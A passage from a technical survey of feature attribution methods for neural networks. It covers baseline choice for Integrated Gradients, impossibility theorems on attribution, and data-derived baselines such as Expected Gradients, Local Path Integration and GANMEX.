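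The scale of the data can decide which pixels match the baseline and therefore score zero. Ancona and colleagues coded handwritten digits from −1 for the background to 1 for the stroke, which makes the usual zero baseline mid-grey. In one of their maps, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of a 0. That space is plausible evidence for a 0, because many other digits have a stroke there, but with a black baseline those pixels would have scored zero.

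### Gradient × Input, occlusion and DeepLIFT

Several other methods also measure contributions relative to a baseline, though the user doesn't always choose it. Gradient × Input, for example, multiplies the gradient by the input. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that this implies a baseline of all zeros. Gradient × Input equals the Integrated Gradients sum with that baseline and a single step.

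In occlusion, the baseline is the replacement value, usually 0. For photographs, the method often covers a whole patch. Ancona and colleagues show that patch size changes the attribution map, and that only larger patches made the main subject stand out.

Shrikumar and colleagues' method, DeepLIFT, runs the network on both the input and the baseline and records every unit's activation. It then makes one backward pass, as backpropagation does, but replaces the slope of each ReLU with the change in its output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. A ReLU whose slope is zero at the input can therefore still pass credit to earlier layers.

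All four methods agree on linear models if they share a zero baseline. Three small non-linear functions show where they part:

| Method, with a zero baseline | min(x1, 1) + 0.5·x2 at (2, 1) | min(x1 + x2, 1) at (1, 1) | min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Occlusion | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| DeepLIFT | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
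| Integrated Gradients | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| Difference in score | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

In min(x1 + x2, 1), either feature alone is enough for the full score, so removing one changes nothing and occlusion gives neither any credit. In min(x1, x2), both features are necessary, so occlusion attributes the whole score to each, and the attributions sum to twice the score. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients give attributions that sum to the correct total, but they assign all of it to the smaller feature. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading because both inputs matter to the minimum, and they offer a second DeepLIFT rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately.

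DeepLIFT takes much less computation than Integrated Gradients, and Ancona and colleagues found that the two agreed closely in most of their experiments. The exception was a text classifier that multiplies internal signals together. DeepLIFT also loses completeness in such networks. Sundararajan and colleagues reject DeepLIFT because it violates implementation invariance.

### Shifting the data without changing the model

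Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether attributions depend on how the data are coded. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs on MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then built a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0. The second network had the same weights and differed only in its first-layer biases, which changed from b to b − w·m, where m is the shift and w the weights of the unit. This cancels the shift exactly, so every activation, prediction and gradient is the same in both networks. Both were 98.3% accurate.

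Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should then give the same attribution for both networks, a property they call input invariance. They repeated the test with a shift that varied across pixels in a checkerboard pattern. They also included Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards through the network in proportion to each unit's contribution, and PatternAttribution, which estimates its reference point from correlations in the training data.

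| Method | Baseline | Shift of −1 | Checkerboard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | same | same |
| Gradient × Input | zero, built in | changed | changed |
| LRP | zero, built in | changed | changed |
| Integrated Gradients | vector of zeros | changed | changed |
| Integrated Gradients | black image | same | changed |
| PatternAttribution | estimated from the data | same | same |

With a black image as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gave the same attributions after the first shift, because Kindermans and colleagues defined black as the lowest value in the data, which moved from 0 to −1 along with the digits. The checkerboard shift did change the attributions, and its squares appeared in the heatmaps. SmoothGrad responded to the shifts in the same way as the method it averaged. Kindermans and colleagues also designed a shift from a drawing of a cat to make Gradient × Input produce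 a chosen picture for a chosen digit.

Suppose someone subtracts 1 from both features in the two-feature model and adjusts the first layer to compensate. The input (2, 1) becomes (1, 0) and still scores 1.5. If the baseline stays at (0, 0), the attribution changes from (1, 0.5) to (0, 0), because the baseline now corresponds to the old point (1, 1), which also scores 1.5. Moving the baseline with the data, to (−1, −1), keeps the attribution at (1, 0.5).

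This works for any constant shift, including the checkerboard, because moving both end points by the same amount leaves x − x′ and all the gradients along the line unchanged. The test is therefore weaker evidence against Integrated Gradients than against Gradient × Input and LRP, whose standard versions don't let users move the built-in zero. It does expose a practical problem for Integrated Gradients users who rely on a default baseline of zero. With the usual ImageNet normalisation, that baseline is the average colour of the training images rather than the black image that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

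### Comparing baselines on photographs

Since any constant colour leaves some pixels without credit, Sturmfels and colleagues compared four alternatives on ImageNet photographs:

- The maximum-distance baseline sets each pixel to the valid value furthest from its own. No pixel can then be close to its baseline value, but the baseline is a kind of negative that still contains much of the original picture.
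- A blurred copy of the photograph removes detail in a way people readily recognise as missing information. It favours edges and fine texture, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes when blurred.
- Uniform noise gives every pixel a random valid value. Some pixels will land near their own value by chance and lose credit, which leaves random speckles in the map.
- Gaussian noise centred on the photograph has the same problem, and its width is one more number to choose.

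Averaging over many random baselines removes the speckles, and Expected Gradients does so with baselines drawn from the training images.

To compare the results, Sturmfels and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified photographs, removed the highest-ranked pixels and tracked the logit of the correct class. Baselines drawn from uniform noise or from training images did better than most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, so a baseline may score well partly because it resembles the way the test removes pixels. In another test, they removed a box around each heatmap's centre of mass. All the baselines then performed about the same and only slightly better than random maps, perhaps because the object is usually in the middle of the photograph. Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best baseline.

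They also warn against choosing a baseline by how sensible its maps look. They trained a network on digits whose top left corner encoded the correct answer as a shade of grey. An edge detector, which ignores the network, produced a convincing outline of the digit. Expected Gradients highlighted the corner, and removing that patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied on it.

The choice of baseline still matters in recent comparisons. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs with the classifier ResNet18, using DiffID, the insertion score minus the deletion score. Higher is better:

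| Baseline | Integrated Gradients | Spectral Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.156 | 0.345 |
| Mean colour | 0.272 | 0.325 |
| Blurred copy | 0.304 | 0.314 |

Changing the baseline nearly doubled the result for Integrated Gradients. The new method, which follows a different path, beats it by 0.19 with a zero baseline but by only 0.01 with a blurred one, so comparing them only at the default zero would have greatly overstated what the path contributes. The insertion test may also favour the blurred baseline, if the test started from a blurred image as it usually does.

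*FRInGe* (2026) still calls the choice of baseline a recurring practical problem. One modest response is to report results from more than one baseline. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) did so for networks that detect depression from brain recordings, using 100 steps from each of two baselines. One was a flat signal of zeros, and the other was noise with the mean and variance of the training data but none of its patterns over time.

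### The case for stating a baseline

*Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) argues that a prediction has no single true explanation, so this variation need not be a defect. Even for a linear model y = Σ w_i·x_i, the attribution w_i·x_i, which seems the only possible one, assumes a baseline of zero. The general attribution for a baseline x′ is w_i·(x_i − x′_i). Methods that don't mention a baseline usually assume one implicitly.

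They demonstrated this with a small network that estimates the average temperature of the globe from a map of one simulated year. It had learned to ignore natural fluctuations and pick out the warming caused by outside influences such as greenhouse gases. For the year 2022, it predicted 15.4 °C. Integrated Gradients then explained this prediction from four baselines:

| Baseline | Prediction there | Difference to explain | Regions that contributed most |
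|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | Most of the zone between 55° south and 55° north |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Northern Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

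A climate scientist could want any of the last three. The second row shows which regions the network uses to tell 2022 from the nineteenth century, and the high latitudes hardly appear in it, although they warmed strongly. The simulated year 2025 had a strong temperature pattern in the tropical Pacific, part of the natural El Niño cycle, but the pattern is missing from the map for that baseline, which suggests that the network had learned to ignore it. The zero baseline, the common default, shows little more than that the tropics are warm, and it is unlike any input in the training data. When Mamalakis and colleagues repeated the analysis with Deep SHAP, a method related to DeepLIFT, the map for each baseline was almost identical to the one from Integrated Gradients, so the differences between rows came from the baselines.

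Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) strengthen this argument in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*. They studied a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that serve as a standard model of chaos in weather research. Because they knew the equations, they could compute what the attributions should be from the physics alone, with separate references for methods with built-in baselines and methods with user-chosen ones. They concluded that the families of methods answer different questions and don't approximate a single true explanation. Even an answer to a well-posed question may not be true of the physical system, since the network's attributions could differ most from the physical ones where its forecasts were best.

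The defence is more convincing for climate maps than for photographs. A scientist may ask why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century, but few people want to know why a photograph is a cow rather than a black rectangle. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that a classifier needs only one baseline, since its classes already supply the contrast, and that this baseline should favour none of them. In the two-feature model, more than one baseline satisfies that rule. Both (2, 0) and (0, 2) score exactly 1, so they lie on the decision boundary and favour neither class. The attribution is (0, 0.5) from (2, 0) and (1, −0.5) from (0, 2), so x2 accounts for the whole positive prediction with the first baseline and counts against it with the second.

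## What theorems on attribution rule out

In the two-feature model f(x1, x2) = min(x1, 1) + 0.5·x2, the gradient at (2, 1) gives x1 a score of zero, while Integrated Gradients from the baseline (0, 0) ranks x1 first. Three theorems from 2019 to 2022 limit how far a better method could combine the strengths of both, though each depends on assumptions that may not hold for a particular network.

### Completeness against weak dependence

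Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, start from linear models. The usual explanation of f(x) = w·x + b is the weight vector w, which is the same for every input. By analogy, they argue that the attribution for a ReLU network should depend only on the weights and bias of the linear piece containing the input, so it stays the same as the input moves within that piece. They call this property weak dependence. The gradient has it, but Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT don't.

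In the two-feature model, the output is 1 + 0.5·x2 for every input with x1 > 1, and Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) gives the attribution (1, 0.5·x2). This is (1, 0.5) at (2, 1) but (1, 2) at (2, 4), so the ranking of the two features flips even though the same linear function applies at both inputs. The gradient is (0, 0.5) at both, but it doesn't account for the constant 1, which makes up two thirds of the score at (2, 1).

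Srinivas and Fleuret define completeness more broadly than the rule that scores must add up. They require only that some fixed formula recovers f(x) from the attribution and the input or, with a baseline, f(x) − f(x′) from the two inputs and their attributions. For a linear model without a bias, the gradient w meets this definition because w·x is the output. They prove that, even with this broader definition, no attribution for piecewise-linear functions can in general satisfy both completeness and weak dependence.

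The proof is a counting argument. A linear piece in d features has d weights and one bias, but an attribution has only d scores. If the scores depend only on the weights and bias, some pieces with different weights or biases must share the same scores, so no formula can recover each piece's output from its scores. For example, replacing min(x1, 1) with min(x1, 1.5) in the two-feature model leaves the gradients at the input (2, 1) and the baseline (0, 0) unchanged but raises the model's output at the input from 1.5 to 2.

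This counting argument works only if the scores vary continuously with the weights and the bias. Otherwise a method could encode the bias and a weight in one score by interleaving their digits, though the resulting heatmap would be unreadable.

The conflict disappears in ReLU networks without biases and when the input and the baseline lie on the same linear piece. A later method, Local Path Integration, comes closer to meeting the second condition by drawing its baselines from the input's neighbourhood.

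The theorem doesn't show which property to give up. Srinivas and Fleuret find it counter-intuitive that the ranking of features can change within a linear piece. In their example, Integrated Gradients gives (10, 6) at the input (4, 4) and (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5), although the output is three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2 at both. But a ranking that changes with the input is correct if the question is how much each feature added to the output between the baseline and the input.

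They also use the conflict to explain two earlier criticisms. Shrikumar and colleagues faulted gradients for missing saturated features, which is a complaint about completeness. Kindermans and colleagues faulted Integrated Gradients for giving different attributions when the data shift, which is closer to a complaint about weak dependence. Some methods, such as SmoothGrad, have neither property. With σ = 1, SmoothGrad gives x1 a score of 0.159 at (2, 1) and 0.023 at (3, 1), although both points lie on the same linear piece, and its scores don't add up to a difference in output.

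### How FullGrad scores the biases

Since d scores are too few, Srinivas and Fleuret add a score for every bias in the network. For a ReLU network they show that

f(x) = Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i + Σ_j b_j · ∂f/∂b_j,

where the first sum runs over the features and the second over the biases. Without biases, doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, which makes the output equal to the gradient times the input. The formula extends this to biases by treating each one as an extra input.

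The input gradients and bias terms, together called full-gradients, are constant within each linear piece and recover the output exactly without a baseline. The two-feature model can be written as the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x1) + 0.5·x2, whose two biases both equal 1. At (2, 1), the features contribute 0 and 0.5, the outer bias contributes 1, and the bias inside the ReLU contributes 0 because that unit is off. These contributions add up to the model's output of 1.5.

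This resolves the conflict but doesn't help a user who wants to know about x1, whose score is still zero. The missing contribution is assigned to a constant that isn't part of the input, and which constant receives it depends on how the network is built. The expression x1 − ReLU(x1 − 1) also equals min(x1, 1), but in a network built that way the contribution of 1 is assigned to the bias inside the ReLU. Full-gradients therefore violate implementation invariance.

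FullGrad turns these numbers into a heatmap. In a convolutional network each bias acts at every position of an internal feature map, so its terms form a small image. FullGrad takes absolute values, rescales each image, enlarges it to the size of the input and adds all the images to a map of Gradient × Input. The result has one score per pixel, so the theorem applies to it too, as Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge.

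The heatmap still did well in their tests. They blacked out the pixels that each method ranked lowest in ImageNet photographs and measured how much the output of VGG-16, an image classifier, changed. FullGrad caused the smallest change, ahead of the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Leaving out the absolute values improved the results on another task, turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by removing pixels, but made the results on the main tests worse.

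### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods all solve the same kind of problem. Each one approximates the network f by a linear function g over some neighbourhood of the input:

g* = argmin_g E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)].

Here ξ is a random perturbation, whose distribution defines the neighbourhood, and ℓ is a loss that measures the mismatch between f and g. Some methods match the outputs of the two functions and others match their slopes. With a baseline of zero, the eight methods are:

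| Method | Neighbourhood of x | What g matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gaussian noise added to x, with a width approaching 0 | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise of width σ added to x | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise of width σ added to x | Outputs |
| Gradient × Input | x multiplied by a random number close to 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | x multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
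| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to 0 | Outputs |
| LIME | Random sets of features set to 0, with more weight on copies close to x | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random sets of features set to 0, with weights from game theory | Outputs |

C-LIME is the LIME variant that Agarwal and colleagues matched to SmoothGrad. KernelSHAP estimates SHAP scores. A feature's SHAP score is the average change in output when that feature is switched from its baseline value to its actual value, taken over every possible order of switching the features. DeepLIFT and FullGrad don't fit the scheme.

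In the row for Integrated Gradients, the neighbourhood is a path. Multiplying x by a random number between 0 and 1 gives a random point on the line from the zero baseline to x. Integrated Gradients computes the average slope along this line, which is the constant slope that best matches the varying slopes in the least-squares sense.

Han and colleagues derive a no-free-lunch theorem from this common form. Let D be the smallest maximum error that any linear function can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least D. This is because the explanation is itself a linear function, so its error is at least D at some input, and therefore in any neighbourhood containing that input.

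Suppose x1 ranges from 0 to 2 in the two-feature model. The gradient at (2, 1) gives the plane 1 + 0.5·x2, which is exact for x1 ≥ 1 but wrong by 1 at x1 = 0. The best single plane for the whole range, 0.25 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, has a maximum error of only 0.25, but it reaches that maximum at (2, 1), the input it is meant to explain.

The theorem rules nothing out if the model is linear, because D is then zero. It also doesn't show that the bad neighbourhood is close to the input or of interest to anyone. Once a user fixes a neighbourhood and a loss, a best explanation exists.

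Tests of explanations also depend on a choice of neighbourhood. In an experiment by Han and colleagues, the methods that did best on each test were those that perturb inputs the way the test does. They trained a network with three hidden layers to predict life expectancy from 20 features of countries, such as economic and health data. They explained 100 predictions and then perturbed the features that each method ranked lowest, where a smaller change in output is better. The methods in the lower five rows of the table did best when these features were set to 0, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when Gaussian noise was added.

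Han and colleagues propose choosing a method whose explanations recover the model exactly when the model is linear. With continuous features, this criterion favours the gradient and SmoothGrad, which return the weights w, over Integrated Gradients, which returns w_i·x_i. That preference doesn't follow from the theorem, and w_i·x_i is just as correct for a user who wants a zero baseline.

### When an attribution is no better than a guess

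Users often take a positive attribution score to mean that raising the feature slightly would raise the output, and a score of zero to mean that the feature doesn't matter. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that neither conclusion is reliable. They cite a study in which researchers took SHAP scores near zero to mean that an eligibility rule for cancer trials had no effect on the survival results.

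The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is linear here if, when the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also assumes that the baseline, or at least part of a set of baselines, lies outside the range of feature values that the user asks about. The class of possible models must include models that combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces further away. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this when the behaviour near the input is piecewise linear.

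Suppose a user wants to decide from the attribution alone whether the output rises or falls with a feature near the input. Let p be the user's chance of being right in the worst case among the rising models, and q the same among the falling ones. The theorem states that

p + q ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rising" gives 1 + 0. Both sums reach the limit of 1 without using any attribution. The same holds for any other pair of local behaviours, such as flat and rising.

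The proof rests on the fact that, for a function h of one feature, completeness forces the score to be h at the input minus h at the baseline. The behaviour near the input can therefore stay fixed while a bend further away changes the value at the baseline, and with it the score. This can pair any local behaviour with any score. Three versions of the two-feature model, which differ only in the term for x1, have the same score of 1.5 at (2, 1) and of 0 at the baseline (0, 0):

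| Term for x1 | Attribution of x1 | Slope at x1 = 2 | Effect of raising x1 slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5·x1 | 1 | 0.5 | Score rises |
| min(x1, 1) | 1 | 0 | No change |
| min(x1, 3 − x1) | 1 | −1 | Score falls |

Every complete and linear method gives the attribution (1, 0.5) for all three models, so a loan applicant could not use it to decide whether to raise x1. The gradient differs between the models, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can be used to answer such questions for small enough changes. How small the changes must be depends on the function and cannot be determined from the gradient.

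### Do trained networks behave like the worst case?

The theorem concerns the worst models in a class, and Bilodeau and colleagues concede that training might never produce them. They respond partly with a calculation for average models. In it, f(x) = a·x² − x, the input is x = 1, and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The slope at that input is 2a − 1, which is positive when a > 0.5. If the baselines average 0 and their squares average between 0.5 and 1, the attribution is positive only when a exceeds some value greater than 2. The two signs therefore disagree for at least 28% of the models, though they would rarely disagree if the baselines all lay close to 1.

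They also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets, such as credit approvals and the ages of abalone, and three image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random starts and explained 20 test examples. They then changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs. They tried to predict from the attributions alone whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

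SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all of these experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to chance on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the tabular networks were simple enough for a gradient to stay accurate across the tested range. Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with zeros, although both were often close to chance.

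The tabular results are more convincing than the image results. The image questions concerned single pixels, but people usually read a heatmap by regions. The software also approximated SHAP by blocking out groups of pixels. Integrated Gradients also ran with only 20 steps, the low end of what Sundararajan and colleagues recommended. The networks were small by current standards, so the experiments don't show how well attributions would work for large modern models.

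Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the question first and then put it to the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters within a certain range, a user can evaluate the model at n random values in that range and see whether the output changes by more than a threshold ε. If the range has width δ and the output never changes faster than L times the change in the feature, the chance of detecting a real dependence is at least

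1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five evaluations detect it with 92% probability. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features tested together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten pixels. In a deep network, L is usually unknown and may be large, which would require even more evaluations.

### Extensions and replies since 2022

The gradient is a less reliable alternative than these results suggest. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how much an explanation narrows down the functions that a model could be computing. They call an explanation informative if the set of functions consistent with both the prediction and the explanation is less complex than the set consistent with the prediction alone. They measure a set's complexity by how well its functions can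 fit random labels.

By this standard, a gradient is fully informative about a linear function, because the gradient and the prediction together determine the function. If the user knows only that the model is differentiable, the gradient is not informative at all, because any candidate function can be changed in a tiny region around the input to match the reported gradient while keeping its value at the other data points.

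Günther and colleagues also show that gradients become informative if the model is known to have low gradients and low curvature, or if the explanation comes with an assurance that it holds throughout a stated neighbourhood. The objection about worst cases therefore requires evidence about the particular network. A limit on steepness isn't enough for complete and linear methods because, as Bilodeau and colleagues note, their theorem still holds under such a limit. Günther and colleagues analyse tabular data and leave the consequences for image classifiers to future work. They doubt that current local explanations are adequate for Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation.

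Another response is to drop completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls completeness and sensitivity overly restrictive and keeps only linearity. It first defines attributions for indicator functions, which are 1 inside a region and 0 outside, then attributes other models by summing the attributions of their indicator parts. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply without completeness, but that alone doesn't show that the resulting scores answer local questions.

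*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and reports that software has checked the proof. The argument starts from equally good models that rely on different features. "Complete" has a different meaning here than in Srinivas and Fleuret's work, because a ranking has no scores to add up, so the result neither extends nor repeats the conflict they found.

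The most direct reply to Bilodeau and colleagues is that a complete attribution is not meant to describe the effect of small changes to the input. *The Explanation Game* (2019) treats SHAP scores as answers to contrastive questions whose reference inputs the user chooses. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses the average output as its baseline, so the scores explain why one prediction differs from the average.

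On this reading, the attribution of 1 for x1 is correct in all three versions of the two-feature model, because raising x1 from 0 to 2 adds 1 to the score in each. The mistake is to use it as advice about raising x1 above 2. This defence only works if users know what the contrast is, so Sarpong and Commey want every heatmap published with its baseline, its path and the distribution of its perturbations. Even then, an applicant who wants to know whether to raise x1 has to evaluate the model at a higher value of x1.

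## Baselines drawn from the data or computed from the model

A complete attribution describes a contrast between the input and a baseline, so a badly chosen baseline explains a contrast that is irrelevant to the user. A user can draw baselines from the training data or compute one from the model instead of picking one by hand. Both approaches still require choices, such as which training examples to draw from or which prediction to treat as neutral.

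### Averaging over training inputs

Expected Gradients uses the training inputs themselves as baselines. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, define the attribution of feature i as

EG_i(x) = E[(x_i − x′_i) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i],

where x′ is a random training input and α a random number between 0 and 1. For a fixed x′, averaging over α gives Integrated Gradients with that baseline, so Expected Gradients is the average of Integrated Gradients over the training data. The attributions add up to f(x) minus the model's average output on those data.

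Averaging reduces the blindness to particular colours, because a black pixel gets credit from every baseline image that isn't black at that spot. But it also combines answers to different questions. Suppose the training data for the two-feature model, f(x1, x2) = min(x1, 1) + 0.5·x2, consist of (0, 0) and (2, 0) in equal numbers. For the input (2, 1), the first baseline gives attributions of (1, 0.5) and the second gives (0, 0.5), so Expected Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5). The two features tie, although x1 ranks first with the first baseline and gets no credit with the second. Averaging the baselines instead of the attributions gives a baseline of (1, 0) and an attribution of (0, 0.5).

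Erion and colleagues needed a fast method because they wanted to use attributions during training, for example to penalise a network whose scores vary sharply between neighbouring pixels. Integrated Gradients would add 20 to 300 gradient computations for each baseline. Expected Gradients needs only one random baseline and one random point per training step, because the errors average out over many steps. Explaining a single prediction takes more samples. In the example above, a single draw gives x1 a score of 2 with probability one quarter and 0 otherwise. Averaging the draws estimates the correct score of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.19 for 20 draws and 0.09 for 100.

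On synthetic data with correlated features, Expected Gradients beat Integrated Gradients on 17 of 18 benchmark measures. Erion and colleagues report p = 7.2 × 10⁻⁵, the probability of at least 17 heads in 18 fair coin tosses. But the measures are variations on one test, so the wins are not independent, and most margins were around 2% or smaller. Users of Expected Gradients still have to choose which data to draw baselines from and how many samples to take.

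### Local Path Integration: baselines from the input's neighbourhood

Most training images have little to do with any particular input. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, find that Expected Gradients often assigns too much importance to irrelevant background, and they draw baselines only from the input's neighbourhood. They also want to recover weak dependence, the property that an attribution depends only on the linear piece that contains the input.

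If the baseline and the input lie on the same linear piece, the gradient w is the same at every point between them, so Integrated Gradients gives feature i the score w_i·(x_i − x′_i). Yang and colleagues reuse Srinivas and Fleuret's example, a function equal to 3·x1 + x2 whenever both features exceed 1. With a zero baseline, the ranking of the two features flips between the inputs (4, 4) and (1.5, 1.5). With a nearby baseline that shifts both features by the same small amount ε, the attribution is ε·(3, 1) at both inputs.

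Their proof, however, leaves out the factor x_i − x′_i, which affects the result. The baseline (1.4, 1.1) lies on the same linear piece as (1.5, 1.5) but gives the attribution (0.3, 0.4), which again ranks x2 first. A shared linear piece therefore isn't enough for weak dependence. A strictly local baseline would also bring back saturation. In the two-feature model, every baseline with x1 above 1 gives x1 a score of zero at (2, 1). Yang and colleagues expect a large sample of neighbours to include pixel values different enough from the input's to avoid this.

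They define the neighbourhood by the model's outputs, since images have too many dimensions to cluster directly:

1. Run the classifier on all training images and record the logits.
2. Group the logit vectors with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Yang and colleagues used nine clusters for the classifier VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34.
3. Divide each cluster into smaller ones. The image nearest to the centre of each subcluster becomes a reference, with a weight equal to that subcluster's share of the images.
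4. For a new input, find its cluster from its logits. Then compute the gradient at one random point on the line from each reference, multiply it by x − x′ and add up the weighted results.

Steps 1 to 3 happen only once per classifier, but they require access to the training data. The neighbourhoods are also far larger than a linear piece. With more than a million ImageNet training images and nine clusters, the average cluster contains over 100,000 images. Local Path Integration (LPI) is better understood as Expected Gradients restricted to images that the classifier scores similarly.

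Yang and colleagues tested LPI on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. LPI and Expected Gradients each used 20 references, and Integrated Gradients used 20 steps from a zero baseline:

| Method | Insertion, VGG-16 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-34 | Deletion, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.356 |
| Gradient | 0.418 | 0.204 | 0.487 | 0.175 |
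| Integrated Gradients | 0.425 | 0.222 | 0.489 | 0.425 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.443 | 0.180 | 0.526 | 0.259 |
| AGI | 0.484 | 0.184 | 0.531 | 0.278 |
| LPI | 0.487 | 0.175 | 0.547 | 0.257 |

High insertion and low deletion scores are better. Yang and colleagues conclude that LPI consistently outperforms all the other methods, but on ResNet-34 the plain gradient has a much better deletion score and a larger difference between insertion and deletion (0.312 against 0.290). Compared with Expected Gradients, LPI clearly improves insertion but barely changes deletion. Its main practical advantage is that it needs fewer samples. With five, it beat Expected Gradients with 20 on a combined measure. Expected Gradients continued to improve with more samples, perhaps because it then happened to draw more images from the input's neighbourhood.

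### GANMEX: a realistic example of another class

Even images with similar logits differ from the input in many ways that don't matter to the user's question. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021), in *GANMEX*, consider a classifier for apples, oranges and bananas. If a user asks why an image is an apple and not an orange, the attribution should highlight colour, because both fruits are round. With a black baseline, explaining the difference between the apple and orange scores doesn't achieve this, because the orange score may stay near zero all the way from the black image to the apple. The attribution then explains only the apple score.

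Their ideal baseline is the closest realistic image that belongs to the other class. For a target class t, it is the image x̃ that minimises

‖x − x̃‖ − log R(x̃) − log S_t(x̃),

where R(x̃) is the probability that x̃ is a realistic image and S_t(x̃) is the classifier's probability for class t. Without the term for realism, the solution could be an adversarial example.

GANMEX approximates this baseline with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Shih and colleagues adapted StarGAN, which converts images from one class to another. StarGAN normally trains its own network to check the class of each generated image, but GANMEX uses the classifier under study, with its weights fixed. A further penalty keeps the generated image close to the input. On randomly coloured handwritten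 digits, a generator without this penalty could change the colour as well as the digit.

To explain why a digit is a 0 and not a 6, the generator turns the 0 into a 6 and uses that as the baseline. It keeps the C-shaped stroke that both digits share, erases the top right and closes the lower loop. The shared stroke gets an attribution of zero because it matches the baseline. Giving zero attribution to pixels that match the baseline is a defect when the baseline is black, but the user wants it here because the shared stroke doesn't distinguish a 0 from a 6.

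Shih and colleagues also checked whether the maps depend on what the classifier has learned. They replaced the weights of a four-layer MNIST classifier with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. A map that reflects the trained weights should gradually lose its structure. Only the maps with GANMEX baselines lost the shape of the digit. It was still visible in the maps from Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion with a zero baseline, and roughly visible in those from Expected Gradients.

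A GAN that trained its own class-checking network produced similar baselines, but neither those baselines nor the maps changed when the classifier's weights were randomised. The test is therefore good evidence for using the classifier inside the GAN. It is weaker evidence about the attribution methods, because randomising the weights also changed the GANMEX baseline, and a new baseline alone can alter a map.

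For a quantitative test, Shih and colleagues used photographs in which an object had been pasted onto a scene, and treated every combination of object and scene as a class. When two classes differ only in the object, the attribution should fall on the object, and when they differ only in the scene, it should fall on the scene. The table shows the average size of the attribution in the shared region divided by its size in the region that differs, so lower is better:

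| Baseline for Integrated Gradients | Objects differ | Scenes differ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.711 | 2.440 |
| Nearest training image of the target class | 0.850 | 1.254 |
| Random images of the target class (Expected Gradients) | 0.610 | 1.074 |
| GANMEX | 0.459 | 1.027 |

GANMEX has the best value in both columns. But when the scenes differ, its value is about 1, which means the attribution is about as strong on the shared object as on the scene that separates the classes. Using random images of the target class as baselines gives close to the same result without a GAN.

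GANMEX users have to name the target class and set the penalty weights. Shih and colleagues found that results depended on the number of classes, the number of images per class and the image size. They left open how to use GANMEX to explain why an image belongs to its class rather than to any of many others.

### The closest boundary point inside the data

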